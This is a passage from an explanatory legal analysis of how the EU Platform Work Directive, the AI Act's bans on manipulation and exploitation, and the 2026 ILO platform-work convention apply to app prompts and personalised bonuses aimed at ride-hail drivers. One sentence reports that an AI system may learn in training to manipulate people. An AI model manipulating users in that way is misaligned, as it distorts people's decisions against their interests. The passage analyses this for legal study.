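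Article 7 bars companies from processing data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state" or using other data to infer it. It also bars them from collecting data about a worker while she is neither working nor offering to work. These limits protect both employees and self-employed people.

Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive would probably not stop software from sending "Can you afford to stop now?" to drivers who work most at the end of the month. The software can select them from trip records alone, without inferring that anyone is worried. Article 7 bars companies from inferring workers' emotional state, health, religion or trade union membership, among other things, but it doesn't list financial need. A company that labelled these drivers "anxious about money" would have a much weaker legal defence, even if it sent them the same message.

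Article 12 comes closest to regulating the log-off prompt. It bars companies from using automated systems "in a manner that puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their health. The ban extends to automated systems that support decisions affecting these workers "in any manner", which should cover software that chooses messages.

The Directive does not define "undue pressure", but the phrase appears in an article on safety and health, next to a duty to assess the risks of accidents and psychological strain. Recital 50 mentions systems that raise the pace of work, reduce the gaps in it and extend it beyond conventional hours. A court would therefore probably give more weight to how hard and how long a system makes people work than to whether a message engages their judgement.

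On that reading, the open offer is acceptable, since 50 trips take about 25 hours at half an hour each. The personalised offer is probably acceptable too, because even 65 trips would take Ben less than 33 hours. The same $60 for 150 trips would be harder to defend. One log-off prompt after four and a half hours of driving is unlikely to count as undue pressure, but a prompt that appears every night after eleven hours might. The question about money is the hardest to defend, because it targets drivers in the weeks when they already work most.

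Article 12 does not protect self-employed drivers, however dangerous the pressure on them. The Directive uses "platform worker" only for someone in an employment relationship, and recital 54 confirms that the safety rights should not apply to anyone else. Many ride-hail drivers would have to show that they are employees before they could rely on Article 12.

Article 5 makes this easier by presuming that the driver is an employee if there are "facts indicating direction and control", unless the company proves otherwise. According to Recital 30, a company can exert control through penalties or "pressure" as well as by direct means. Ana could therefore use the streak bonuses and log-off prompts as evidence that the company controls her work. If she won, she would gain protection from undue pressure. But national law and court decisions determine what counts as direction and control, and an incentive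 that she can ignore may not be enough.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly bans manipulation, but only in serious cases. Article 5(1)(a) applies to AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

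The European Commission interprets these words in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* and takes positions on several questions that divide philosophers. The ban can cover a technique that isn't hidden, because people who notice an influence still "may not be able to control or resist" it. It can also cover manipulation that nobody intended, since a system may learn to manipulate people in training. The Commission cites the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues on this point. It also draws on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision.

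A regulator could therefore accept that the log-off prompt uses a manipulative technique, even though the $90 figure is true and nobody planned to exploit Ana. The prompt would probably still be legal, because the Commission interprets "appreciable impairment" as a substantially reduced ability to decide, and Ana knows what another trip pays and how to stop.

Significant harm would be even harder to establish. The guidelines treat short-term, reversible effects as less serious "unless they occur frequently". Suppose the prompt leads Ana to take one extra trip on five nights a week for 50 weeks. She works 125 more hours a year and nets $2,250 more, so she is better off financially. To show harm, she would need evidence of effects such as exhaustion or a greater risk of accidents. A single driver can rarely produce such evidence, but a regulator might by comparing thousands of drivers with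 and without the prompt.

The personalised offer is unlikely to meet the conditions either, because missing a $60 bonus later is a small loss. However, Ben does not know that his effort raises his target, and the Commission considers understanding how an AI system may affect one's behaviour part of making an informed decision. The guidelines count personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when they use transparent algorithms and give users control. If the app explained Ben's target and let him choose the standard one, the offer would fit that description well. The open offer may not involve an AI system at all, and drivers can read its terms.

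### Drivers who are short of money

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban requires distorted behaviour and significant harm but, unlike the ban on manipulation, does not require a system to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission gives the example of software that uses low-income postcodes to target advertisements for predatory loans.

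The question about money resembles this example. Most of the late-month drivers who received it were short of money, so the trip pattern is a proxy for financial need, much as a postcode is. But being short of money before payday may not qualify, since the guidelines mention extreme poverty and over-indebtedness, and exclude feelings such as loneliness that anyone might have.

The company's knowledge could matter too. According to the guidelines, a system that happens to disadvantage poor people because its data are biased does not automatically exploit them. But a company may be responsible if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing. Managers who see each month which drivers get the question would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

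The AI Act also bans most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that this ban does not cover fatigue, which the Commission treats as a physical state. A company may therefore use AI to detect that a driver is tired and suggest a break. The company could also use that information to prompt her when she is least likely to resist. The ban would not cover this either, but it might break Article 7 of the Directive if a court regarded tiredness as part of her "state of health".

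Fines for breaking the bans in Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the severity of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. A high threshold makes sense for a law with such penalties, but it means the bans don't cover most small manipulations at work.

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include systems used in employment, do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

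### The international convention

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency where governments, employers and workers agree labour standards, adopted its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). This treaty, Convention No. 193, covers platform workers whatever their employment status, although governments may exclude limited categories of workers or platforms. It takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it, so it cannot be in force before June 2027.

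Three articles deal with automated systems. Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, that the systems monitor them or make decisions about their work, and how far this affects their working conditions or access to work. Article 14 calls on governments to ensure "responsible use" of the systems. Article 15 gives workers, on request, a written explanation of "significant decisions that adversely impact their working arrangements and access to work". Workers can also get a review if the platform withholds money it owes them, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement.

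None of these articles mentions bonuses or other incentives. Suppose Ben completes 55 trips but the app counts 54 and refuses him the $60. He can ask for a review, because the dispute is about money he says he has earned. If he wants to know why his target was 55, Article 15 probably doesn't help him. Article 13 would require the platform to tell him that software affects his working conditions, but unlike the Directive, it would not require the platform to explain how his own behaviour influences its decisions. The open offer and the log-off prompt raise no issue under Article 15 either, since neither takes away pay or access to work.

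Companies can object that detailed explanations would reveal confidential business information, which is also why they keep scoring formulas secret. The International Labour Organization addresses this concern in Article 24, which directs governments to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information". Confidentiality is a weak reason not to answer Ben's question, because a company can tell him that his target is based on his last few weeks without revealing the formula.

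Governments can object that one set of rules will not suit every country, since platform work is better than informal work in some places and worse than the secure jobs in others. The Convention addresses this objection partly by leaving a lot to national law. For example, it requires a minimum wage for platform employees where the country has one, but asks governments only to "give consideration" to extending this to the self-employed. Because of this flexibility, a country could ratify the Convention and do almost nothing about incentives.

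### Bonuses that leave nothing to appeal

These laws all have difficulty with offers that look like benefits. A worker who loses her account is worse off, so a legislator can give her a right to reasons and a review. It is less clear that Ben has lost anything. His target of 55 trips gives him a chance to earn $60 more than in a week without a bonus, but Ana can earn the same bonus with five fewer trips. A law that protects people only from "adverse" decisions needs to specify which comparison counts, but the Convention doesn't specify one.

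The difficulty grows if Ben accepts the target and meets it, because the company then pays him what it promised and he has no unpaid money to claim or penalty to challenge. His success may raise the next target, but he can refuse each new offer too. The Directive goes further than the Convention here, because it lets him find out how his record affects his targets and probably ask about a particular one. However, it doesn't give him a right to Ana's 50-trip target.

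A law can avoid the problem by regulating how companies pay. In Italy, Law 128 of 2019 barred companies from paying self-employed delivery riders by the number of deliveries unless a collective agreement provided otherwise, and required a minimum hourly rate. A rider does not have to prove that anyone manipulated or pressed her, or even know how the software works. But the law did not cover drivers who carry passengers, and extending it to them could well prohibit the open offer along with the personalised one. Ana would then be sure of her hourly pay but might lose a $60 bonus that she understood and wanted. The log-off prompt would remain legal because it involves no extra pay.
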